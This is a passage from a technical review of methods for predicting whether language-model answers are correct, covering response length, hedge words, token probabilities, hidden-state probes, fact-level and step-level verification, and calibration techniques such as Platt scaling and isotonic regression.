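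They also tested whether the training method was responsible for the link between length and correctness. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning models, divides a response's reward or penalty by its length, which can encourage long wrong answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out this division. Length predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after the variant. The division therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the signal was weak in all three cases.

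### When length stops working or reverses

The table below shows the AUROC of response length in several settings. A value below 0.5 means longer responses were more often correct. The Gemma-3-27B figure comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026).

| Generator | Trained to reason | Questions | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | NonambigQA (short factual answers) | 0.434 |
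| Qwen2.5-7B | No | TriviaQA | 0.538 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | Yes | NonambigQA | 0.746 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | Yes | TriviaQA | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-27B | No | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.929 |

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes informative only after a model has been trained to reason. Althoubi disputes this. He tested eight models on five benchmarks, including two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for the models that reasoned first and 0.878 for those that didn't.

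He attributes the difference to the format of the answer. Length had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on mathematics questions with open-ended answers, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. But all the open-ended questions in this comparison were mathematics, so the subject might matter as much as the format. TriviaQA also has open-ended answers, and length hardly predicted correctness there for Qwen2.5-7B.

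A simpler explanation fits both studies. Length can help predict correctness only if it varies with how difficult the question is for the generator. Even without training for reasoning, a model writes longer solutions to harder mathematics problems, but it may answer both easy and hard trivia questions in one sentence. After that training, it writes a chain of thought that can get longer when the answer is uncertain.

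The relation between length and correctness can also reverse when a correct claim needs more explanation. In the classroom study, the label for getting students to relate to another student's ideas had longer rationales when it was correct, with a median of about 22 words, than when it was incorrect. Ahtisham and colleagues point out that a good rationale for this label has to describe the teacher and two students. A classifier trained on the whole dataset would need to combine length with the label to learn this exception.

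Devic and colleagues found that length also tended to predict correctness less well, as measured by AUROC, on the hardest questions, where the generator's accuracy was low.

### Hedging and length are hard to separate

Words such as "maybe", "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where a model could have continued in very different ways. Devic and colleagues call these words forking tokens. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 tokens with the most uncertain continuations gave an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly higher than using length. Counting a single token, usually "maybe", gave 0.724. This second figure is probably a little high, because they chose the best token for each dataset using the same data they used to calculate the AUROC.

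The number of forking tokens is strongly correlated with length, and researchers disagree about which feature explains the other's predictive power. Devic and colleagues argue that length is predictive because longer chains contain more forking tokens. Althoubi argues the reverse, that forking tokens are predictive because their number rises with length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedges had an AUROC of 0.807. When he subtracted the number of hedges predicted from each response's length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

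This is good evidence that raw hedge counts mostly measure length on these problems, but hedges may still help predict correctness. If uncertainty makes a response both longer and more hedged, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of uncertainty. When Althoubi divided the number of hedges by length instead, the AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.611, which is still above chance.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared correct and incorrect responses while controlling for length, the model and the problem. On one set of tasks, incorrect responses had a significantly higher density of hedges. On another, the estimated difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. The classroom study measured hedges per 100 words, so length alone can't explain its result either.

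*SELFDOUBT* proposes a ratio of hedges to explicit self-checks. Both counts grow with length, so the ratio partly cancels the effect of length. It also distinguishes doubts that the model went on to check from doubts that it dropped. Qwen3-8B's passing mention of 1957 in the Toyota example is the kind of unresolved doubt that the ratio should pick up.

### Token probabilities

For each token it writes, a language model assigns a probability to every possible token. Two features come from these probabilities. The surprisal of the chosen token is −ln p, where p is its probability. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible tokens. It is high when many continuations are plausible.

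The simplest score, sequence probability, is the sum of the surprisals of all the tokens, which equals the negative log-probability of the whole response. In the most direct comparison with features of the text, Devic and colleagues found that sequence probability had an average AUROC of 0.744 over the ten datasets, compared with 0.738 for forking tokens and 0.728 for length. Access to the probabilities therefore added little. Sequence probability also depends on length, since every extra token adds to the total surprisal.

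Averaging the surprisals removes this dependence but can hide a single improbable token. Suppose a model gives a probability of 95% to 19 tokens of a 20-token answer and 30% to the other, a digit in a date. The average surprisal is 0.11, about the same as if every token had a probability of 90%, yet that one digit may decide whether the answer is correct.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, designed a score to preserve such spikes. It needs no labels and combines three quantities:

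- the entropy of the tokens, weighted by position
- the highest entropy in any short stretch of the answer
- the total surprisal, partly adjusted for length

A second version, TRACE+, fits a logistic regression to a larger set of these features, including answer length and the trend in entropy. Both versions use the tokens of the answer as the model wrote it, but not its meaning.

Xu and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to arithmetic problems, trivia, questions about passages in several languages, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The average AUROC was 0.772 for TRACE, 0.792 for TRACE+, and 0.758 for sequence probability. Across seven other models, TRACE+ averaged 0.817, while the best competing score for each model averaged 0.764.

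The spikes are probably not the main reason for the improvement. Removing answer length from TRACE+ lowered its AUROC from 0.792 to 0.757, no better than sequence probability. Removing the local entropy features lowered it only to 0.786, and removing the local surprisal features made no difference. But TRACE+ still had the highest AUROC within groups of short, medium and long answers, so it measures more than length.

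The type of error matters more. TRACE+ had an AUROC of 0.927 for answers with wrong numbers, 0.836 for wrong names and other short spans, and 0.607 for false factual claims. A model may assign low probability to a digit in a calculation, but it can assign high probability to every token of a common misconception.

### How uncertainty changes along the reasoning

The scores in TRACE cover a finished answer. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, followed uncertainty through the chain of thought. At each token, they computed three measures:

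- **Entropy**, as defined above.
- **Commitment to the token**, p(1 − p), which is highest when the probability is 0.5.
- **Sensitivity to the weights**, the squared size of the gradient of the probability with respect to the model's parameters. A large value means that small changes to the weights would change the prediction, which they take as a sign that the training data gave it little support.

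They computed each measure both for the next token and for the model's eventual answer, which gives six curves per response. They summarized each curve by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the reasoning, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A logistic regression on these 30 features predicted whether the final answer was correct. The table compares the regression's AUROC with that of Self-Certainty, an existing score for how concentrated the token probabilities are, averaged over the response.

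| Generator | GSM8K: 30 features | GSM8K: Self-Certainty | ProntoQA: 30 features | ProntoQA: Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The features worked well on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K for most models. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, they were nearly useless for two of the five models. Self-Certainty was a weak baseline in several cases, and comparing the features with length would have been more informative.

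Uncertainty was generally higher throughout incorrect responses and fell less as the reasoning went on. The paper's abstract and detailed analysis associate a steeper decline with correct answers, but its discussion associates a steeper slope with incorrect ones. The relation between correctness and how closely the uncertainty curve followed a straight line reversed between Llama-3.1 and the models trained to reason.

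In one example, Qwen3 had to calculate how much more likely, as a percentage, one result of a die roll was than another. It correctly worked out probabilities of 50% and 25%, but then treated "how much more" as a ratio and answered 200% instead of 25%. The uncertainty curve rose to about 2.4 times its local average where the model chose the ratio. But the curve also peaked elsewhere, so this peak alone wouldn't have located the error.

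Grünefeld and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K from the first 300 tokens, and suggest that developers could stop a bad attempt early. Models that aren't trained to reason can often solve a grade-school problem in about 300 tokens, so for some of these models those 300 tokens may be most of the response.

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that the model's confidence near the end of its reasoning carries more information about correctness than its confidence earlier on. They trained NeuralConf, a small neural network whose only input is a sequence of confidence values, one for each token. Each value is the average of −ln p over the 20 most likely tokens at that position, where p is a token's probability. The value is high when one token is much more likely than the others, because the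 other 19 then have very low probabilities.

The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model to sample 128 chains of thought for each of 1,200 questions per dataset. They kept all responses to a question in the same data split, unlike in the classroom study. On GSM8K, MATH and science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the network separated correct from incorrect responses better than the model's average confidence in its last tokens did. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice reading problems with tempting wrong options, the network was only modestly better than chance for this model, though it did much better with a 7-billion-parameter model.

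NeuralConf improved accuracy only slightly when Liu, Liu and Ran used it to weight the votes of the 128 responses to each question. Compared with a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. With 300 test questions per dataset, these gains amount to about two, one and two questions. The majority vote left little room for improvement, and the network may also have learned more about which questions are hard than about which response to a given question is right.

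The probability a model assigns to its answer can become misleading after a chain of thought. Althoubi fitted a linear model to six signals to predict correctness and found that, for Qwen3-8B, answer probability had a positive weight without reasoning but a negative weight with it. The sign didn't change for the 32-billion-parameter version. Because the six signals are related, the negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that a high answer probability would predict errors on its own. The result still fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that answer probability is less informative after reasoning.

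### Hidden states and the claim alone

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at each of its layers. A probe, like the one that Kapoor and colleagues trained, is a small classifier that reads these vectors. The simplest kind is linear and computes

P(correct) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is a hidden state, w and b are trained weights, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Probes can use information that the model encodes but doesn't express in its text or token probabilities.

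Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, tested probes on claims with no question, context or reasoning. An example is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris." They compared 18 methods on nine datasets, with claims from people, templates and language models. Their own method, INTRA, has three steps:

1. At each of the model's middle layers, take a weighted average of the tokens' hidden states, with weights learned in training.
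2. Apply a linear probe to each average to get one probability per layer.
3. Put these probabilities on a common scale and combine them with a linear regression.

Three small open models read the claims: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. The probes were trained on claims from only one of the nine datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over all datasets and, except for GPT-4.1, over the three models.

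| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, an earlier probe | Hidden states at one layer | 0.680 |
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | 0.688 |
| Prompted score | The model's written judgment | 0.720 |
| INTRA | Hidden states at several middle layers | 0.733 |
| Prompted score with web search | Search results and the written judgment | 0.775 |
| Prompted GPT-4.1 | A much larger model's written judgment | 0.840 |

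Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that hidden states tend to be more useful than token probabilities. This holds for INTRA but not for the older probe, which did no better than sequence probability. INTRA beat prompting the same model by only 1.3 points, but it takes much less compute because the prompted model first writes out its reasoning.

Using GPT-4.1 helped far more than reading the hidden states of a small model. A probe can only extract information stored in the model, and a larger model stores more facts.

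Sequence probability did worst on claims about obscure people and things, and improved with the subject's popularity. This is probably because the model gives an unfamiliar name a low probability whether or not the claim about it is true. INTRA's performance varied less with popularity.

An AUROC of 0.73 from the claim alone is about what length achieved in Devic and colleagues' tests, but the two figures come from different datasets. A claim-only probe relies on the reading model's stored information about the subject, while length reflects the generator's difficulty in answering, so the two are natural features to combine. The fact-checking study did not give its probes the reasoning, so it did not measure how much they would gain from it.

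### Which features can outsiders use?

The features differ in how much access to the generator they require:

| Feature | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Word counts, hedges and length | The full text of the reasoning |
| Surprisal and sequence probability | The probability of each token the model wrote |
| NeuralConf | The probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each step |
| Entropy, as in TRACE | The probabilities of all possible tokens |
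| Hidden states and sensitivity to the weights | The model itself |

According to *SELFDOUBT*, commercial interfaces to reasoning models withhold the token probabilities of the reasoning, and Xu and colleagues list this kind of restriction as a limitation of TRACE. Users who see only a summary of the reasoning may not be able to measure features of its text either, although they can still get its length if the interface reports how many reasoning tokens they are billed for.

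An outsider can also run an open model over the text a commercial model returns and use the open model's token probabilities or hidden states as features. Vazhentsev and colleagues did this with claims from GPT-3 and other models. These features reflect the open model's estimate of the claim's plausibility, but not the commercial model's uncertainty when it generated the claim.

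## What does checking each fact in the reasoning add?

A developer can split the reasoning into atomic facts, estimate whether each one is true, and combine the estimates into a probability for the claim, rather than scoring the reasoning as one text. Checking each fact shows where an answer may have gone wrong, and a search engine can supply evidence that the classifier's parameters lack. But a false fact is only moderate evidence that the answer is wrong. In the most direct comparison outside mathematics, scoring each step did no better than scoring the whole text.

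### Combining the estimates

Suppose the reasoning for a claim rests on three facts. Each is true with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If all three are true, the claim is correct with probability 0.95, because the conclusion might still not follow. If any of them is false, the claim is correct with probability 0.3, because the generator may reach the right answer anyway. Then

P(all three true) = 0.9³ = 0.729

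P(claim correct) = 0.729 × 0.95 + 0.271 × 0.3 ≈ 0.77

The facts in a model's reasoning are often not independent. In the Toyota example, Qwen3-8B dated both the first US sale and the first US dealership to 1958. A single mistake about the launch year could make both dates wrong. If three facts are always true or false together, the chance that all are true is 0.9 rather than 0.729, and the claim's probability rises to 0.885. If half of each fact's 10% risk of error comes from a shared source, the claim's probability is about 0.83. If no two facts are ever false at once, it falls to 0.755. So when each fact scores 0.9, the claim's probability can be anywhere from 0.755 to 0.885.

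A common shortcut is to multiply all the scores, which here gives 0.9³ × 0.95 ≈ 0.69. That is the probability that the facts are all true and the claim is correct. It leaves out cases in which the claim is correct despite a false fact, which make up 8% of all cases. The error grows with the number of facts. With ten facts and otherwise the same numbers, multiplying gives 0.33, while the full calculation gives 0.53.

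The values 0.95 and 0.3 have to come from graded answers, so this method needs training data too. A developer could also learn the whole combination from data. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separate estimates aren't enough when statements depend on each other. It trains a classifier that takes a graph of connected statements, with a score for each, and predicts whether the whole graph is factual.

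### How often do true facts go with right answers?

Gekhman and colleagues measured this for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which answered each question 100 times with reasoning turned on. They used language models to extract the facts from each chain of thought and remove those that only repeated the question or gave away the answer. Their search-enabled checker then judged each remaining fact separately. They dropped chains that contained no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't settle. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

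| Questions | All facts true | At least one fact false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions (four question types) | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The 0.3 in the worked example is close to these results, but the 0.95 is much too high. If we replace it with the measured values, three facts with scores of 0.9 each give the claim a probability of about 0.37 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.61 on EntityQuestions. Without other evidence, even a perfect fact-checker could not raise the SimpleQA-Verified probability above 0.414.

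One reason is that the researchers removed the facts closest to the answer. For example, they would probably have removed "Toyota's first US sale was in 1958" and kept any background facts about the company. A practical system should check the sentence about the first sale, but that is nearly the same as checking the claim itself. A developer with a search engine can check the claim directly, and should compare any fact-by-fact method with this simpler one.

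### Do false facts cause wrong answers?

Hard questions may lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared chains of thought for the same question. They used questions with at least ten chains that contained a false fact and at least ten that didn't, and left out questions that the model always or never got right. For each question, they plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy without one. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. Gekhman and colleagues interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts reduce accuracy even after controlling for difficulty.

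This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each point can come from as few as ten chains, so the accuracy rates are noisy. Noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if false facts make no difference. The average gap within questions would be a clearer measure.

Another of their results suggests that most of the gap in the table comes from differences between questions. They simulated a system that keeps only certain chains for each question, then averaged the accuracy over questions:

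| Chains kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only true facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Reasoning chains with only true facts were right 41.4% of the time when pooled, but 31.3% when each question counted equally, because many of these chains come from easy questions. Requiring the facts to be true added only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points to the gain from requiring facts at all. A correctness classifier can still benefit from the larger pooled gap, though less if it already takes the question as input.

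There is better evidence that recalling facts helps a model answer. Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its earlier chain of thought. Over repeated attempts, the model found the right answer more often with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave a wrong name without reasoning and named the seventh king with the meaningless text. It correctly answered Birendra when the prompt included facts about the other kings.

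However, these lists weren't filtered for truth, and the researchers did not replace a true fact with a false one in otherwise identical reasoning. A false fact could mislead the model, or poor recall could cause both the false fact and the wrong answer. In either case, the false fact would help predict that the answer is wrong, but correcting it would improve the answer only if it had misled the model.

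### Weighing passages that disagree

Search results often conflict, so a checker has to decide which to believe. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) does this with a graphical model, which represents a joint probability as a product of simple functions called factors. Each atomic fact and each retrieved passage is a variable that can be true or false. A fact starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and a passage starts with a high probability, such as 0.99.

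A language model reads a passage and a fact, judges whether the passage entails the fact, contradicts it or does neither, and gives a probability p for that judgment. The system turns each entailment or contradiction into a factor, a number that depends on whether the passage and the fact are true. For an entailment, the factor is 1 − p when the passage is true and the fact is false, and p otherwise. For a contradiction, it is 1 − p when both are true, and p otherwise. The system multiplies the factors for each combination of true and false values. To get a fact's posterior probability, it adds up the products for the combinations in which that fact is true and divides by the total for all combinations.

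In an example from the paper, one passage supports a fact with p = 0.8 and another contradicts it with p = 0.9:

| | If the fact is true | If the fact is false |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.800 | 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206 |
| Contradicting passage | 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.900 |
| Product | 0.0864 | 0.1854 |

The fact's posterior probability is 0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.1854) = 0.32. The paper then adds a third passage that contradicts the contradicting one, and the fact's probability rises to 0.59. The size of the rise depends on p, the probability that the language model assigns to the new contradiction. If the third passage also starts at 0.99 and p is 0.9, the same formulas give only 0.41.

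A correctness classifier's probability could replace the starting value of 0.5. If the classifier had given the fact a probability of 0.8, the two original passages would lower it to 0.65, compared with 0.32 when starting from 0.5. This seems a natural way to combine the two methods, but it would count some evidence twice if the classifier had learned about the subject from the same web pages.

Marinescu and colleagues tested the system on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with an average of 31 facts each that people had labelled as supported or not. They compared it with three methods that prompt a language model to judge each fact. FactVerify is the one from *FactBench*. These are the results with Llama-3.1-70B, where the last column is the average error in the estimated share of supported facts per biography:

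| Method | F1 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| FactVerify | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| VeriScore | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| FactReasoner, using only the passages retrieved for each fact | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| FactReasoner, using all passages for every fact | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, also using relations between passages | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The improvement came from comparing every fact with every passage. When each fact was compared only with its own passages, the probabilistic model did no better than the prompts. Including relations between passages added nothing. A prompted method might therefore also improve with the extra passages, although fitting them all into one prompt would be hard.

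Marinescu and colleagues tested whether relations between passages matter more when sources conflict. They used 1,000 true claims, each with one passage that supported it and another that contradicted it. With Llama-3.1-70B, FactReasoner accepted 88% of the claims without using the relation between the two passages and 83% when using it. The best prompted method accepted 35%.

But every claim in this test was true, so a system that accepted everything would have scored 100%. When the two passages start with the same probability and have equal values of p, FactReasoner's formulas give exactly 0.5. FactReasoner must therefore have accepted most claims because the language model was more confident about support than about contradiction. That could reflect better evidence for true claims, or a general bias toward finding support, which would lead FactReasoner to accept false claims too. A test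 with false claims would distinguish these explanations.

Four other datasets had no human labels, so finding more supported facts on them could mean better recall or more mistakes. Both labelled tests also reduce the posterior to a yes-or-no verdict, so they don't show how well calibrated it is.

### Does the claim follow from the facts?

A conclusion can be wrong even when every fact in the reasoning is true. In an arithmetic example from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the final step used the right six quantities and calculated correctly but multiplied the wrong pairs, giving 22 instead of 20. The step passed automatic checks of both its inputs and its arithmetic.

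Errors can also carry forward from one step to the next. A checker that judges a step against everything written before it may accept a conclusion because it follows from an earlier false statement. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, avoid this with a method called ARES, which averages over the possible sets of sound premises:

score = Σ P(set of premises) × P(step follows from that set)

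Three facts give eight such sets, which the worked example reduced to two cases. The number of sets doubles with each extra fact, so ARES samples them instead of checking them all. It includes each starting premise with a given probability and estimates how strongly the included premises entail the next step. It then adds that step to the premises with the estimated probability, and continues this way to the end of the reasoning. It repeats the whole process many times and averages the results.

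ARES was by far the best method on synthetic logic problems from which the researchers had removed a necessary rule. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, its F1, averaged over sound and unsound steps, was 0.903, compared with 0.628 for a prompted judge. In one example, a step relied on a rule that didn't exist, and the next step followed correctly from that step. ARES rejected both, while the judge rejected only the first.

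ARES's advantage nearly disappeared on more natural reasoning. On a set of long chains, ARES scored 0.708, and checking each step against all earlier ones scored 0.699. On a set of mathematics solutions, the prompted judge was about as good as ARES. You et al. explain that errors carry forward less often in these datasets, and that the labels don't always record it when they do.

ARES also measures whether a step is sound, not whether it is true. If a claim needs all three facts from the worked example, removing one may reduce the claim's entailment score to zero, even though the claim could still be correct 30% of the time. Using the ARES score as the probability that the claim is correct would then repeat the mistake of multiplying the steps' probabilities.

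Premises that the generator never states are harder to check. Qwen3-8B's argument for 1958 assumes that Toyota "came" to the United States when it first sold a car there, not when it first imported one. Checking the sales date and the dealership date wouldn't expose this assumption. A strict entailment checker might flag the argument, but it might also flag sound arguments that omit common knowledge.

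### Scoring steps or the whole text

Much of the work on step-level scoring comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as correct or not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this work with showing that supervising individual steps can improve reasoning. According to *Stop Summation* (2025), developers typically use the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution.

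Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether the advantage extends to other subjects. They trained four verifiers on the same base models. Two gave scores directly, with one scoring the whole solution and the other scoring each step. The other two checked the solution in writing before scoring it, one as a whole and the other step by step.

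In mathematics, direct scoring worked better when the verifier scored each step rather than the whole solution, as in earlier research. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects including law and health, the two direct verifiers were about equally good at choosing the best of several solutions. The verifier that wrote out a check of the whole solution did best, and the one that wrote out a check of each step did worst.

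Lee and colleagues identify several reasons:

- **Recovery from mistakes.** Developers train step-level verifiers to treat everything after the first false step as false. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a false step but reach the right answer, and the step-level verifiers did especially badly on these.
- **Length.** Every extra step is another chance for a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it will flag something in 10% of flawless five-step solutions and 64% of flawless fifty-step ones.
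- **Label errors.** People labelled the mathematics steps, but a language model labelled the steps for MMLU-Pro. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the human labels, the direct step-level verifier got much worse.

Better labels might therefore help step-level scoring, although relabelling with another language model did not improve the verifier that wrote out its step checks. Taking the lowest, average, product or last of the step scores gave similar results for choosing between solutions, but these numbers can differ greatly when used as probabilities.

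A verifier that scores a whole solution can also use its individual steps. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, whole-solution verifiers performed much worse. Incoherent text may have caused some of this drop, but the verifiers clearly didn't rely on the final answer alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to reason before judging and rewards it only for correct verdicts on final answers. The verifier becomes better at checking steps in its own written reasoning without receiving step labels.

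### Steps that state facts

Separating what a step asserts from what it infers helps in evaluating factual reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the two separately in medicine and mathematics by checking the facts in each step against outside sources and measuring how much the step raises the probability of the final answer. In the Toyota example, a sentence with the wrong sales date would fail the factual check but might score well on the second measure because it leads straight to 1958.

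*SAFE* (2026) uses a similar division for questions that require combining several passages. Each step is tagged as a fact taken from a passage, an inference or the final answer, and the verifier names the type of error. The verifier treats the passages as the only source of truth, so it checks whether they support a step rather than whether the step is correct. *FaithMed* (2026) scores steps in medical reasoning on how well the model asks the question, searches for evidence, appraises it and applies it.

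This detail helps a person who has to correct an answer. To find out whether it also helps predict if the claim is correct, a developer could add the step scores to the input of a whole-text classifier and see whether its AUROC or Brier score improves on new questions.

### Extraction errors and cost

All these methods depend on the list of facts being complete. If the extractor misses one of the three facts in the worked example, the calculation uses 0.9² instead of 0.9³ and gives the claim a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.77. Splitting one fact into two lowers the probability if the formula treats the halves as independent. Marinescu and colleagues warn that their results depend on the prompts and models used to split and rewrite the text. ARES relies on another system to split the text, and it can't find an error inside a single statement.

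The amount of computation also rises quickly. For a biography with 31 facts and three different passages for each, comparing every fact with its own passages takes 93 calls to a language model. Comparing every fact with every passage takes 2,883, and also comparing the passages with each other brings the total to about 11,400. The probability calculation takes less than 0.05 seconds. For a chain of ten steps, ARES needs 265 samples per step to keep its error below 0.1 with 90% confidence. However, it reuses repeated judgments and often works nearly as well with 17 samples.

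Written checks are also slower. In Lee and colleagues' tests, both direct verifiers took 0.0005 seconds per solution, while the written checks took 0.057 seconds for whole solutions and 0.031 seconds for steps.

Checking only the statements on which several attempts disagree saves money. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, sampled three chains of thought per question and sent at most three conflicting statements to a larger model, without the final answers. If the larger model refuted a statement that supported the majority answer, the original model tried the question once more.

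Checking each fact brought only small gains over a simple majority vote for the extra work involved. It raised average accuracy over five datasets from 72.1% to 72.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.2% to 66.6% for Llama3.1-8B. Among 4,868 questions, it corrected 63 of Qwen's answers and made 29 correct ones wrong, while for Llama it corrected 38 and made 7 wrong.

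## Do the probabilities match the actual accuracy?

A trained classifier's probabilities can closely match the language model's accuracy on average, especially after a developer corrects them with a few hundred graded answers. But a classifier can look well calibrated on average even though its scores are far too high for answers whose reasoning wavered and too low for the others, because these errors cancel out. Developers can correct the errors separately for each group if they have enough graded answers in each.

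### Ranking and calibration are separate

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them can worsen calibration without changing AUROC. For example, squaring the scores of a perfectly calibrated classifier turns a score of 0.5 into 0.25, but half of the claims that now score 0.25 are still correct.

Rescaling scores can also bring probabilities closer to the actual accuracy. Xu and colleagues computed TRACE scores from token probabilities and entropies. The raw scores had an AUROC of 0.772, an ECE of 0.163 and a Brier score of 0.182. Rescaling them to fit held-out graded answers cut the ECE to 0.092 and the Brier score to 0.154, while the AUROC stayed at 0.772.

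Calibrated scores can be useless for ranking answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Xu and colleagues' generator answered only 86 of 817 questions correctly. A score of 0.105 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.094, but it couldn't rank the answers. After calibration, all 19 existing methods in their comparison had a Brier score of 0.093 or 0.094, although their AUROCs ranged from 0.435 to 0.661. When so few answers are correct, a useful ranking can have nearly the same Brier score as a constant.

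### Three ways to correct the scores

Post-hoc calibration needs only the classifier's score for each claim and whether the claim was correct. The classifier must not have trained on these claims, because it may be more accurate and more confident on them than on new ones. Three standard methods fit different kinds of curve to these data.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. As *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes it, the method converts a score p to log-odds, stretches and shifts the result, and converts it back to a probability:

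z = ln(p / (1 − p))

p̂ = σ(Az + B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A and B are the values that give the lowest cross-entropy on the graded answers. If A is 1 and B is 0, the scores don't change. In one example from *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), A is 0.25 and B is −0.45, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.52 and a score of 0.99 into 0.67. Temperature scaling, which Kapoor and colleagues used, is a simpler version that, for a yes-or-no score, keeps B at 0. It can make scores more or less extreme but can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

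Histogram binning sorts the graded claims into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of claims in its bin that were correct. If 70 of the 100 graded claims with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct, a new claim with a score of 0.85 gets a probability of 0.7. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of claims.

Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data, assuming only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm pools neighbours that break this rule:

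1. Sort the claims by score and write down their outcomes, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
2. Where a value is followed by a lower one, replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, treating claims with a shared average as one block, until no value is followed by a lower one.

The five example claims used earlier to explain AUROC and ECE had scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes break the rule, so the algorithm replaces both with 0.5. The corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A new claim with a score of 0.85 would then get a probability of 1 based on only two claims, which shows how easily the method overfits a small sample.

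### How much data the corrections need

Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it can work with few graded answers. The other methods need enough graded answers for each step of the curve. If a bin holds ten claims and its true accuracy is 80%, the observed share of correct claims has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 100 claims, it is 4 points. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten claims per bin, which still allows a lot of noise.

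*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but overfits more easily. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested both methods on answers to mathematics questions. It found that 50 graded examples were enough to improve calibration substantially, and that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with either of the other methods changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

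According to *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), histogram binning has proven calibration guarantees that hold for any data distribution, while those for isotonic regression hold only as the sample size approaches infinity.

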